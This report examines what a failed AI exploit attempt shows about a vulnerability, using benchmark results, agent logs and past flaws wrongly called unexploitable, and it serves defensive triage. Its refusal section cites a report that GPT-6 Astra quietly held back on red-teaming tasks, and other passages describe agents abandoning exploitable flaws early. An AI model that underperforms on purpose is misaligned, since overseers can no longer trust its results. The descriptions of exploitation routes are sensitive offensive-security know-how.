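Wang and colleagues emphasise the differences between the models instead. Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit 56 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 the only one to exploit another 26, which suggests to them that running several agents could find more than the best single one. The gain is smaller than GPT-5.5's overall score might suggest. GPT-5.5 exploited at most 50 per cent of all exploitable flaws, but only 29 of the 82 or more that Claude Mythos Preview missed, which is at most 35 per cent. If both agents failed to exploit a flaw, a 30 per cent prior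 probability that it is exploitable would fall to no lower than 8.7 per cent.

### Newer models

Later models score higher on ExploitGym. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 42.4 per cent for that model and 30.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also lists 30.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 28.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 22.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The two Fable scores come from Mythos, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

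These figures are hard to combine with the earlier ones because the conditions differ. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual six-hour limit, though it says the limit would have had little effect because the models are so fast. It does not give the number of tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks instead of 898 (502 on ordinary programs, 181 on V8 and 186 on the kernel). Anthropic also has the model being tested judge its own exploits.

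The results for GPT-5.5 show how much the conditions can matter. It scored 13.4 per cent in the experiments by Wang and colleagues but 25.95 per cent in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), an announcement of new security tools. More time might account for part of the difference. OpenAI may also have counted flags captured through unintended flaws, since its announcement does not mention a judge and its figure is close to the 23.4 per cent of tasks on which GPT-5.5 captured flags in the original experiments. By August, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI had moved to its own new implementation of the benchmark, so its scores may not be comparable with each other either.

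If GPT-6 Astra did face the original 898 tasks under the original rules, its 42.4 per cent would mean that it exploited 381 flaws. That score fits 898 tasks better than 869, because no whole number of successes out of 869 rounds to 42.4 per cent, although an average over several runs could. If at least 381 flaws are exploitable, the highest possible two-hour sensitivities fall to 41 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, 31 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. However, if OpenAI counted every captured flag, GPT-6 Astra could have exploited well under 381 of the intended flaws, and these lower limits would not follow, so the limits based on 239 flaws are safer.

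Better agents can only add to the list of flaws known to be exploitable, so the upper limit on an older agent's sensitivity can fall but not rise. If the counting rules were the same, GPT-6 Astra's score means its sensitivity on these tasks is at least 42.4 per cent, so its failure to exploit a flaw lowers a 30 per cent prior probability that the flaw is exploitable to 19.8 per cent or less. The exact figure depends on how many exploitable flaws it missed, which can't be worked out from its score.

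The ranking of models can change with the time available. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 came close to Claude Mythos 5 when both had two hours per task. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 fell behind when they had six hours. According to a later Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 improved on Claude Mythos 5.

High scores on old flaws may also be partly due to a model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 serious V8 flaws that were at most three months old. GPT-6 Astra, which had a perfect score on the original ExploitBench, scored 39.0 per cent on the new test. Familiarity with the older flaws could explain the drop, but so could the new flaws themselves, since OpenAI notes that some may not allow code execution under the test's conditions. As with ExploitGym, nobody knows the highest achievable score.

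GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 per cent on the same new test when the harness limited it to 300 turns and 11.5 per cent when it ran into fewer limits. The flaws and the model were the same, so the harness alone roughly halved the measured success rate.

### A direct measurement on web flaws

If every flaw in a test has a working exploit, the number of exploitable flaws is known. CVE-Bench is such a test, made up of 40 critical vulnerabilities in real web applications. An agent's score on it therefore estimates the agent's sensitivity, the share of exploitable flaws it can exploit.

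*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses CVE-Bench to test a system, also called AXE, that tries to confirm vulnerability reports. The system receives the suspected type of weakness, the file and lines where it seems to be, the application's source code and a running copy. One agent plans an attack, a second looks up facts in the source code, and a third sends requests to the application. A separate program then checks for an effect, such as a changed database or access to a file the attacker should not be able to read. If the attack fails, the planning agent revises it, up to a total of five attempts.

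AXE exploited 12 of the 40 vulnerabilities. Sajadi and colleagues also gave a single agent the same information and budget, and it exploited seven. Agents without the source code or the vulnerability's location exploited four. CVE-Bench had earlier tested ZAP, a conventional web scanner, which found none. The table also shows how a failure by each would change a prior of 30 per cent that a vulnerability is exploitable.

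| Tool | Exploited, of 40 | Sensitivity | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXE | 12 | 30% | 23.1% |
| Single agent, same information | 7 | 17.5% | 26.1% |
| Agents without source code or location | 4 | 10% | 27.8% |
| ZAP scanner | 0 | 0% | 30% |

These figures are rough because they come from so few flaws. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for AXE's sensitivity runs from about 18 to 45 per cent, so the probability that a flaw is exploitable after AXE fails could be anywhere from 19 to 26 per cent. ZAP had no successes, and the formula for that case gives an upper limit of about 7 per cent for its sensitivity.

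Sajadi and colleagues treat a successful run as a reason for the maintainers to act. In 11 of the 12 successes, AXE's written instructions were good enough to reproduce the attack. In their view, a failed run does not disprove the report, which should stay in the queue for manual review.

AXE would probably do worse on an ordinary backlog of scanner findings. Sajadi and colleagues located each flaw by hand, using patches, security advisories and public exploits, whereas a code scanner may point to the wrong lines. In a separate case study, however, AXE confirmed a known vulnerability from several imprecise scanner findings that pointed to the same underlying problem.

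### Attacks on current systems

Both benchmarks specify the flaw to exploit. FrontierCyber, by the AI security company Irregular, gives a model a goal on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted vulnerability or prepared route. Depending on the challenge, the model has to find a new vulnerability or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The results by predicted difficulty were as follows.

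| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A model may fail because it never found a flaw, or because the system has none that would achieve the goal, so these figures are not sensitivities for a given finding. Comparing the models still reveals misses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges, so at least that many were solvable. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore solved at most 40 per cent of the solvable challenges, and at least 52 of its 192 failures were on systems that a model could break.

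GPT-6 Astra found a memory error in a widely used open-source database and used it to run code on the server. The exploit worked on several release lines, including the latest. Astra also found a flaw that let a phone app with permission to read text messages change or delete them. Irregular says that GPT-5.6 Sol did not identify several of the previously unknown vulnerabilities that Astra exploited, including some in widely deployed software and mobile systems.

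Predicted difficulty was a poor guide to which challenges the models would fail. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard than on the Medium. So a team can't assume that an agent would have exploited a flaw just because the flaw looks simple to an expert.

Neither model solved an Elite challenge, and Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. But OpenAI reports that in other tests, led by experts, the same model used previously unknown vulnerabilities to execute code in hardened browsers. The tests may have differed in their targets and in how much human guidance the model received. Still, anyone who concluded from the FrontierCyber failures that the model could not exploit a hardened browser would have been wrong.

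### What the tests leave out

The benchmarks cover only part of the software that security teams have to protect. ExploitGym contains no flaws in Windows, iOS or Android, and its browser tests cover only the V8 engine, not a complete browser. AXE handles only web applications whose source code is available. An agent's sensitivity on flaws in closed-source Windows programs, for example, could be very different from the figures in the tables above.

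ExploitGym gives its agents more help than many real findings would, including an input that triggers the flaw. But the test is too strict in other respects, since an agent that finds a way to read any part of a program's memory still fails. Wang and colleagues add that more attempts, task-specific instructions and specialised analysis tools might raise the scores.

As in Pu and colleagues' kernel tests, extra attempts may help less than the formula for independent attempts predicts. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of tasks in one attempt on SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled programs without their source code. It solved 68.7 per cent within four attempts, compared with the 96 per cent the formula predicts.

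The published scores also come from models without their usual safeguards. OpenAI says the first public release of GPT-6 Astra refuses to create exploits. In an earlier OpenAI test, the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of a set of advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version for approved defenders, completed 95 per cent.

An agent's score on easier tasks doesn't show how often it misses exploits that exist. OpenAI reported in the same announcement that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent on CyberGym, which only asks an agent to trigger a known flaw, and 25.95 per cent on ExploitGym. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that scores on many older benchmarks were also so close to the maximum that they hid differences between models. Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit new flaws in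 open-source software, and both made some progress in about 80 per cent of cases. However, Claude Mythos 5 gained full control over which code the program runs next with 13 of the flaws it found, while Claude Opus 5 did so with only four.

Even a benchmark that contains only exploitable flaws is biased, because a flaw can enter it only after someone has exploited it. Suppose 100 flaws are exploitable and people have built exploits for the 60 easiest. If a tool exploits 40 of those 60 but only 4 of the other 40, its measured sensitivity on the flaws with known exploits is 67 per cent, while its true sensitivity across all 100 is 44 per cent. This gap matters most for findings without a public exploit, which are the ones a team is most likely to give to an automated exploiter.

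## Why do attempts fail when an exploit exists?

An agent that refuses the task in its first reply and one that runs out of time one step short of an exploit both count as failures, but a team can learn very different things from them. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 50 per cent when it is allowed to work, but a safety filter blocks one run in five. A team that knows only that a run failed has to use an overall sensitivity of 40 per cent, which lowers a 30 per cent prior probability of exploitability to 20.5 per cent. If the team can see in the log which runs the filter blocked, it can keep the estimate at 30 per cent for those findings and lower it to 17.6 per cent for the other failures.

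### Refusals and safety filters

AI companies restrict offensive security work in several ways. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, classifiers that screen for misuse while the model is in use, and detection after the fact. Special access for security researchers may remove the classifiers but leave the trained refusals in place. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments under such access, but GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 23. Those 36 refusals make up about 4 per cent of GPT-5.4's failures, so they explain little of its low score.

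When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5, refusals explained all the failures. In 88.2 per cent of runs, the run ended before the agent had used a single tool, which is easy to recognise in a log. The other runs lasted an average of 4.4 requests to the model, and the agent did no more than look around the system. In a summary of results, these refusals could be mistaken for short, weak attempts.

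How a block appears also depends on how the team accesses the model. OpenAI says that when a safety check interrupts GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT or in its coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action. In the programming interface, which automated tools use, the task stops. A harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools) has to record that stop, or it will look like any other failure.

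Teams that use ordinary public models should expect many refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5 per cent of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing logins. OpenAI repeated the test with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved defenders that removes the filters. The model still completed only 2.0 per cent, so nearly all of the refusals came from its training. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, completed 57.3 per cent.

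These refusal rates don't apply to every kind of task. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 30.3 per cent of the ExploitGym tasks in OpenAI's own tests without production safeguards, so it can't have refused 98 per cent of them. The wording of a request and the kind of target probably affect how often the model refuses. OpenAI says, for example, that the model refuses tests against live production systems even without filters.

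The public version of GPT-6 Astra reviews code and writes patches, but at launch it refused to write exploits. OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction for approved defenders. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a specialised model for finding and validating exploitable vulnerabilities, introduced on 5 November 2026. Readers therefore can no longer tell what a team tested from the model's name alone. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* lists three levels of access and first illustrates the difference with a request to build a proof of concept for a published vulnerability.

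A team can test whether a refusal caused a failure by repeating the attempt with access that permits exploit development. It can also give the original tool a flaw with a known exploit, described in the same way and on the same kind of target. If the tool refuses that too, its failure on the original finding is not evidence that the flaw is not exploitable. This check is less reliable for a model that accepts the task but quietly holds back. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did this on red-teaming work.

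### Giving up early

Some agents accept the task but conclude, after studying the flaw, that it can't be exploited. Wang and colleagues often saw this in the logs of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 ended early so often that they did not give it the highest available reasoning setting, as they did the other models. It exploited 7 flaws, fewer than half as many as its predecessor.

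A team can sometimes spot the habit from run times. Failures usually take longer than successes, because an agent that has no exploit yet keeps trying. GPT-5.5's successful runs lasted 50 minutes on average and its failed runs about 73. But Claude Opus 4.7's successful runs averaged 22 minutes and its failed runs only about 14. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failed runs averaged about 76 minutes, so a team would have had to read its logs to notice the habit.

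A run's length can also mislead, because a two-hour log may contain only a few minutes of work on the given flaw. In a few of the runs that Wang and colleagues inspected, the agent decided that this flaw was not exploitable and looked for a different one by reading source code or even by fuzzing.

The V8 flaw whose triggering input crashed only a debug build shows how convincing the reasons for giving up can be. Google's fuzzing system reported it in October 2025 with a five-line input that made one of the debug build's extra internal checks fail. The release build only returned an error message, so many engineers would reasonably have closed the finding.

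GPT-5.4 first confirmed that the fuzzer's input did not corrupt memory on the release build. It then found that the flaw depended on the general form of the object that the script passed to the engine, not on the particular value in that input. With an object of a different form, the same flaw let it read a small amount of memory it should not have had access to. Its direct attempt to fetch the secret flag from the remote target failed, but it kept going. It found a way to read memory anywhere in the process and eventually executed code.

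GPT-5.4 succeeded only with several defences turned off, but the flaw was still far more serious than it appeared from the fuzzer's input. That input was only one way to reach the flaw, so its being harmless on the release build was weak evidence that the others were harmless too.

An agent can also be right to dismiss an alert as a false alarm. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes VulnSage, which tries to build an exploit for each alert from a code scanner for JavaScript and Java libraries. One of its agents can stop an attempt early if it concludes that the alert is a false alarm. Of 40 sampled alerts for which VulnSage failed to build an exploit, 21 were false alarms, and the system gave the correct reason for each.

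That sample doesn't show how often VulnSage dismisses a real vulnerability. Many scanner alerts have no flaw behind them, while every flaw in ExploitGym comes with an input that triggers it. So "not exploitable" is more likely to be correct about an unchecked alert than about a flaw that someone has already triggered.

When an agent concludes that a vulnerability is not exploitable well before its budget runs out, the log should record what it tested first. A team can then ask a fresh agent to refute that conclusion, telling it to use the whole budget and try inputs that differ from the original trigger.

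### Limits on time, turns and context

A time limit can stop an agent before it finishes a working exploit. In ExploitGym's two-hour runs, 36 per cent of GPT-5.5's attempts and 24 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's ran out of time. If none of those runs had already succeeded, they account for about four in ten of GPT-5.5's failures and three in ten of Claude Mythos Preview's. The remaining failures had other causes, so extra time alone would not have prevented them.

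Even when a run hits its time limit, more time might not have helped. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after 30 minutes, so a timeout after two hours is about as informative as one after six. But Claude Mythos Preview was still succeeding after the second hour, so a two-hour timeout is much weaker evidence about the flaw. A team can learn which pattern its own tool follows by running it on flaws with known exploits and recording when it succeeds.

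Some harnesses limit the number of turns, the steps in which the model acts and sees a result. On OpenAI's test of 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026, such a limit cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 11.5 to 5.5 per cent. OpenAI calls the lower score an artifact because customers would not face that limit.

GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0 per cent on the same test. If that score counts only exploits of the specified flaws, at least 39 per cent of the tasks were possible, so Sol's sensitivity (the share of possible tasks it completed) was at most 14 per cent with the turn limit and 29 per cent with fewer limits. A failure by Sol would then lower a 30 per cent prior probability that a flaw is exploitable to no less than 26.9 per cent with the turn limit and 23.2 per cent with fewer limits.

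A limit can also lower one model's score more than another's. On the original ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length.

Rounds of feedback matter for similar reasons. VulnSage runs each candidate exploit, analyses the errors and tries again, up to 20 times per alert. When its first candidate failed but a later one worked, the repair took eight rounds on average. Without this feedback, it built 69 per cent as many exploits on a benchmark of vulnerable JavaScript packages. AXE, the system for web applications, gained less from repetition. It exploited 10 of 40 vulnerabilities on the first attempt and two more over the next four attempts.

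Attempts can also fail when the model is given too much code. VulnSage normally selects the code along the path from an attacker's input to the dangerous operation. When Chen and colleagues supplied a library's entire source code instead, the system built 57 per cent as many exploits for real JavaScript packages and 48 per cent as many for Java. In about a tenth of the missed cases they examined, the code did not fit into the model's context window. In the rest, it fitted, but the model failed to pick out the relevant part.

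If the agent was still making progress when it reached a limit, the natural test is to continue from the saved state with a larger budget. If the agent never opened the relevant files, the team should narrow down the code it supplies before giving the agent more time.

### Misreading the flaw and missing its preconditions

An agent can have permission, time and the right files and still misunderstand the vulnerability. Sajadi and colleagues looked for such errors in AXE's 28 failures on CVE-Bench. Every vulnerability in that benchmark is exploitable, so each failure missed an exploit that exists. The team excluded three cases unsuited to AXE, for example because the source code was unavailable. Two researchers then read the logs of the other 25 runs, found where each first went wrong and agreed on the causes, which could be several for one run.

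| Cause | Runs, of 25 | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Misread what the flaw allows | 15 | Wrong assumptions about logins and permissions |
| Attacked the wrong place | 11 | Wrong entry point into the application |
| Did not meet the preconditions | 11 | Ignored a required login or role |
| Built a faulty request | 6 | Wrong values, such as an incorrect file path |
| Used its attempts badly | 5 | Repeated an action that had already failed |

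In 19 of the 25 runs, the planning agent made the first mistake, not the agents that read the code or sent the requests. Sometimes the label on the finding misled it. For example, if a flaw was labelled "path traversal", the planner might consider only reading files, even though the flaw let an attacker create or delete them. In three runs, the planner assumed the application had a defence, such as a sandbox, that it did not have. In two, it declared the flaw unexploitable before it had explored enough to know.

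One vulnerability could be exploited only after a separate request had loosened a setting. The application's replies indicated that its configuration was blocking the attack, but the planner never looked for a way to change that configuration and kept ordering the same direct request. In another run, the agent sent malformed requests that produced no visible response. It took the lack of response as a sign that the application was blocking the attack, and sent more requests with the same fault.

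The percentages come from one system, AXE, running on GPT-4o, an older model with a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. Current models may make these mistakes less often. The logs still show what to look for, such as an agent that never logs in although the feature requires an account, or one that doesn't change its plan after error messages.

A more direct check is to record which parts of the program each attempt executes. *POC-GYM* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. In 116 of 338 runs, the generated program passed the system's own checks, which included printing a success marker, but only 65 of those programs had reached the vulnerable code. The other 51 were false successes. The same kind of trace is just as useful for interpreting failures. If no attempt reached the vulnerable code, the run tested whether the agent could find a route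 to it and hardly tested the flaw itself.

A rerun can supply what the agent missed, such as the correct entry point, a suitable account or the setting that must be active. Oke and colleagues ran this kind of test on rConfig. Their tool failed when it had neither the public advisory nor scanner findings, but succeeded when it had either one. If the agent still fails after it has reached the code with every precondition met, the failure is stronger evidence that the vulnerability is not exploitable.

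Outside the benchmark, AXE sometimes failed without missing a usable exploit. Sajadi and colleagues gave it nine scanner findings from Letta, an open-source platform for AI agents. It built exploits for four of them, after early requests failed because they were not in the form the application expected. The researchers inspected the other five by hand and found no route that an outsider could use in the configuration they tested.

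### Varying an attempt that cannot work

Feedback helps an agent repair an exploit that is nearly right, but it can also keep the agent working on a bad idea. Of the 40 failed VulnSage alerts that Chen and colleagues examined, 10 required inputs with a complicated structure, such as text that encodes a valid PNG image. In these cases the system started from an unsuitable candidate and altered it in every round in ways that could not have worked, so its 20 attempts provided little more evidence than one.

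In the log of such a run, the exploit changes from round to round, but the entry point, basic plan and error stay the same. Long sessions can make this worse. OpenAI notes that when a model summarises earlier work to free space in its context window, the summary can leave out why a fix failed, and the agent may then try the same fix again.

Chen and colleagues suggest that VulnSage might succeed in these cases if it started again from scratch. They don't report trying this, and it may not work often, since a second run in Pu and colleagues' kernel experiment triggered only 16 per cent of the flaws that the first had missed. A restart would also need different settings or input, because VulnSage uses a fixed random seed and sets its models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero. Otherwise, it may well choose the same bad candidate again.

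A better rerun would discard the old candidate, use more randomness or a different model, and require a plan that does not depend on the failed one. A team with 20 attempts could also split them into two independent runs of ten, but would then miss some exploits that need many rounds of repair.

### A test environment unlike production

Sometimes the exploit is sound but the test system lacks something it needs. Of the 40 failed VulnSage alerts, 21 were false alarms. Nine of the other 19 failed because the test machine lacked system packages that VulnSage was not allowed to install. A production server that has those packages could be open to attack.

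People have the same difficulty with published exploits. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked security researchers to reproduce 150 known vulnerabilities from public reports. The researchers reproduced 42 directly, and 118 in total after filling in missing details and repairing code. Of the other 32, 22 failed because of the environment, for example because the vulnerable version was no longer available.

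One of the 150 was Dirty Cow, a well-known flaw in the Linux kernel. The published program at first produced only errors because of an incompatible compiler version that the report had not mentioned. A company testing its own current product should have fewer such problems than researchers rebuilding software from as long ago as 2003. But its test setup may still use a different compiler, have an optional feature switched off or lack an account type.

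Kernel exploits are especially sensitive to differences in version and configuration. Wang and colleagues explain that these can change the kernel's behaviour so much that an exploit has to be tailored to each build. Exploiting many kernel flaws also depends on the timing of events that the attacker cannot fully control, so a correct exploit may fail on one run and work on the next.

Before an attempt, a team can run the original triggering input on the test system. If nothing happens, the flaw may be absent from that build, or the setup may be wrong. But the build may still be vulnerable, as in the V8 case, where the fuzzer's input did nothing harmful on a vulnerable release build. The team should therefore check the source code or version history to confirm that the flawed code is present. If the agent built an exploit that failed, the team can rerun it several times on a copy of the production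 configuration without the agent.

### A success check that ignores lesser harms

A run can also fail because the success check tests for one kind of harm and the attacker achieves another. ExploitGym counts only code execution, so it scores even a sandbox escape as a failure if the attacker doesn't run code. In the V8 case, GPT-5.4 could read memory anywhere in the process before it could execute anything. If its time had run out at that point, ExploitGym would have recorded a failure, although an attacker with that access could have stolen any secrets the process held.

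Checks for several kinds of harm can still be too narrow. AXE tests for unauthorised writing by requiring the agent to create a particular file. Sajadi and colleagues point out that a real flaw might let an attacker write files only under certain names or in certain folders. An agent that fully exploited such a flaw would still fail the check.

This cause leaves traces in the log, such as private data in a response, a changed record or a service that stops responding. If the team has kept the log and the final state of the system, it can run further checks on the old attempt. Otherwise, it can repeat the attempt with a smaller goal, such as reading one protected value.

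### What a failure record must contain

ExploitGym offers a good model for part of the record. Wang and colleagues list the exact version of each model where one is available, the version of the agent software and the reasoning setting. They also state that each agent had four processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, and that it could reach only a short list of outside sites for installing software. Someone interpreting a single failed attempt needs to know the following:

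- which version, build and configuration of the software the tool attacked, with which defences on, and how the team confirmed that the flaw was present;
- which model and agent software the tool used, with what level of access, instructions and settings, and on what date;
- what information the agent had, such as source code, an advisory, a triggering input or a user account;
- how much time and how many turns it was allowed, and how much of that it spent on this finding;
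- what ended the run, whether a refusal, a filter, a limit, a technical fault or the agent's own verdict;
- how far the attempt got, including whether it reached the vulnerable code and what partial control it gained;
- which kinds of harm the success check could detect;
- whether the same setup succeeded on a comparable flaw with a known exploit.

The date matters because companies change their models' safeguards, sometimes within weeks. People easily forget to describe the success check. Dang and colleagues examined about 456,000 public reports meant to help others reproduce a flaw, and found that only 0.8 per cent included a way to tell whether the attempt had worked. Databases that required contributors to fill in a form generally had more complete reports, which suggests that a team should make its tool include these items in its output rather than rely on people to remember them.

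The record should also include the full log of commands and responses. After each unsuccessful run, AXE summarizes the strategies it tried, but Sajadi and colleagues needed the complete logs to establish why the runs failed. For the run with the malformed requests, a summary based on the agent's interpretation could say that the application had blocked the attack, and only the requests themselves would show that the application had never received a valid one.

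## What has happened to vulnerabilities once judged not exploitable?

Engineers judged flaws unexploitable long before automated exploiters existed, and attackers or researchers have proved some of those judgments wrong. In several cases, the engineers published their original judgment, so readers can see what they overlooked.

### Ivanti's VPN appliance

Ivanti Connect Secure is an appliance that lets employees connect to their company's network from outside. Anyone on the internet can send it requests, and an attacker who takes it over gains access to the internal network. By February 2025, Ivanti had found a buffer overflow in the appliance's web server. The server copied the sender's network address from each request into a 50-character buffer without checking whether it fit. But it copied only digits and full stops, so an attacker could overwrite memory using only those eleven characters.

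This severely restricts the usual attack, which replaces the return address with the address of useful code. Rapid7, a security company that later studied the flaw, found that any address an attacker could write with those characters pointed to nothing in the server's memory. According to Help Net Security's *Ivanti VPN customers targeted via unrecognized RCE vulnerability (CVE-2025-22457)* (2025), Ivanti decided that the flaw did not allow code execution and fell short of a denial of service, an attack that makes a service unavailable. A Google report by Wolfram, Edie and colleagues (2025), *Suspected China-Nexus Threat Actor Actively Exploiting Critical Ivanti Connect Secure Vulnerability (CVE-2025-22457)*, gives a slightly different account, in which the flaw was initially considered a low-risk denial of service.

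Ivanti fixed the flaw in a general update on 11 February, treating it as a product bug rather than a security vulnerability, so customers had no particular reason to hurry. The earliest attacks investigators found were in mid-March. Wolfram and colleagues attribute them to UNC5221, their label for a suspected Chinese espionage group that had been attacking similar devices since 2023. They think the group probably studied the February patch and worked out, "through a complicated process", how to run code on unpatched appliances. The attackers then installed a backdoor and tried to alter the tool customers use to check appliances for tampering. Ivanti published a security advisory on 3 April, 51 days after the patch.

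Finding the flaw in the patch took some effort because the update also switched on some mitigations, which changed thousands of functions, according to *Is The Sofistication In The Room With Us?*, an analysis by another security company, watchTowr. The company still found the flaw within about a day of the advisory. A very long row of digits was enough to crash the server, and watchTowr was surprised that Ivanti's routine fuzzing had not revealed this.

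Rapid7 went from a first crash to code execution in about four business days. Its exploit relied on another value that the vulnerable function uses, a record of the current request. The restriction to eleven characters blocked only the most obvious route. Ivanti's statement seemed to rule out any exploit, but its reasoning supported only the claim that the usual kind would not work.

Rapid7's researchers also knew from the start that an exploit existed. Engineers who think there is only a 5 per cent chance of one will probably give up sooner, so four days is not a fair estimate of how long Ivanti would have needed to reach the right answer in February.

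The damage was limited partly because Ivanti had fixed the flaw anyway. Ivanti's security chief, Daniel Spicer, told Help Net Security that customers on supported versions had a much lower risk and that the company had detected possible break-ins at a limited number of customers. But Ivanti did not patch an older version of the product that had lost support in December 2024. Two other Ivanti products had the same flaw, though there was no sign that attackers had targeted them. Their patches were not due until 19 and 21 April, more than nine weeks after the first one. Releasing the first patch without a warning also gave attackers an advantage, because they could learn about the flaw from the patch while customers did not know it was important.

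### Apache's web server

In June 2002, attackers took even less time to disprove a judgment about Apache, a widely used web server. On the 17th, Mark Cox (2002) announced in *Apache httpd* that the server mishandled certain requests sent in chunks. Apache had to publish early because a security company had released details of the same flaw. Cox warned that attackers could execute code on Windows and probably on 64-bit systems, but wrote that on 32-bit Unix systems the resulting overflow would only crash the process handling the request.

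Red Hat reached a similar conclusion. It told customers in a security notice, *RedHat* (2002), that its investigations showed that nobody could use the bug to gain remote access to 32-bit Red Hat Linux.

On 20 June, the Apache Software Foundation (2002) replaced its announcement. Someone using the name Gobbles had proved that attackers could exploit the flaw on 32-bit systems after all, and exploits were already circulating. The foundation had first stated that the overflow "will" cause a crash on 32-bit Unix. It changed "will" to "should" and added that quirks in some 32-bit platforms made them exploitable.

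Red Hat's narrower claim is less clearly wrong. *Apache 'chunk handling' vulnerability* (2002), an entry on the Linux news site LWN, lists 32-bit Linux as only potentially exploitable. By early July, the entry also included a warning about a worm (a program that spreads itself between machines) that used the Apache flaw.

### One zero byte in glibc

The third case involves a smaller error and a much longer search for an exploit. In July 2014, Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, reported a flaw in glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. In some circumstances, the library wrote a single zero byte past the end of a block of memory, into its records of which blocks are in use. The library checked these records for damage, so many people doubted that the flaw was exploitable. Ormandy (2014), in *CVE-2014-5119 glibc __gconv_translit_find()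 exploit*, complained that the issue had been "largely dismissed and downgraded in severity".

Ormandy's colleague Chris Evans (2014) tried to exploit the flaw in a real program, pkexec, which runs with administrator rights. The zero byte could make the library treat a block of memory as free when it was still in use. The library then read the last four bytes of that block as a size. Evans could not control these bytes, and their value always sent the library to an address that made the program crash. At this step, which the write-up calls "Despair", Evans considered three other ways to use the damaged records, but all of them seemed to be blocked or to need more control than the flaw gave.

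Evans got past this obstacle by using an unrelated bug in pkexec. The program failed to release some of its memory, which looked harmless but let Evans fill memory with chosen data until the fixed value pointed into that data. Evans then found that the library protected one of its internal lists against tampering but not a second one. The finished exploit gave an ordinary user full administrator rights. It failed about one time in eight because of randomised addresses, but an attacker could run it again.

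If an automated exploiter had stopped at the step called "Despair", its log would have looked like good evidence that the vulnerability was not exploitable. The log would have contained a working trigger, an exact explanation of the crash and an analysis of the alternatives, all correct. But the exploit depended on another bug, which the original report did not mention, in a part of pkexec unrelated to the overflow.

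The result also depended on the system Evans chose. The exploit worked on the 32-bit edition of Fedora, which Evans picked because the 64-bit edition would have been harder. On Ubuntu, the extra byte did no damage along the same route, because a certain folder's name had an even number of characters. Someone who tested only on Ubuntu might have concluded that the flaw was harmless everywhere.

Evans argues that the industry should stop debating whether particular bugs are exploitable and spend the time fixing them. This is good advice for a flaw in a library that most Linux systems share, where one small fix protects very many users. It is less helpful to a team that has hundreds of findings and must decide which to fix first.

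### A crash in F5's BIG-IP

In a more recent case, from October 2025, the company F5 published a flaw in the part of its BIG-IP network appliances that controls users' access. Rapid7's *F5 Networks* (2025), a database entry, preserves the original description, in which certain traffic could stop the process that handles network traffic. The entry's severity rating was based on a complete loss of availability but no effect on the secrecy or integrity of data.

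In late March 2026, F5 reclassified the flaw as one that lets an attacker without an account execute code. F5's updated record, *BigIP APM Vulnerability* (2025), gives it a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10. SecurityWeek's *F5 BIG-IP DoS Flaw Upgraded to Critical RCE* reports that F5 had learned of attacks using it. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 27 March and urged federal agencies to install the patch within three days.

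The original description mentioned only a crash. It did not rule out code execution, but readers may have assumed that a crash was the worst that could happen. Ben Ronallo, an engineer at the security company Black Duck, told SC Media that organisations may have put themselves at higher risk if they postponed the patch because the flaw was "only a DoS".

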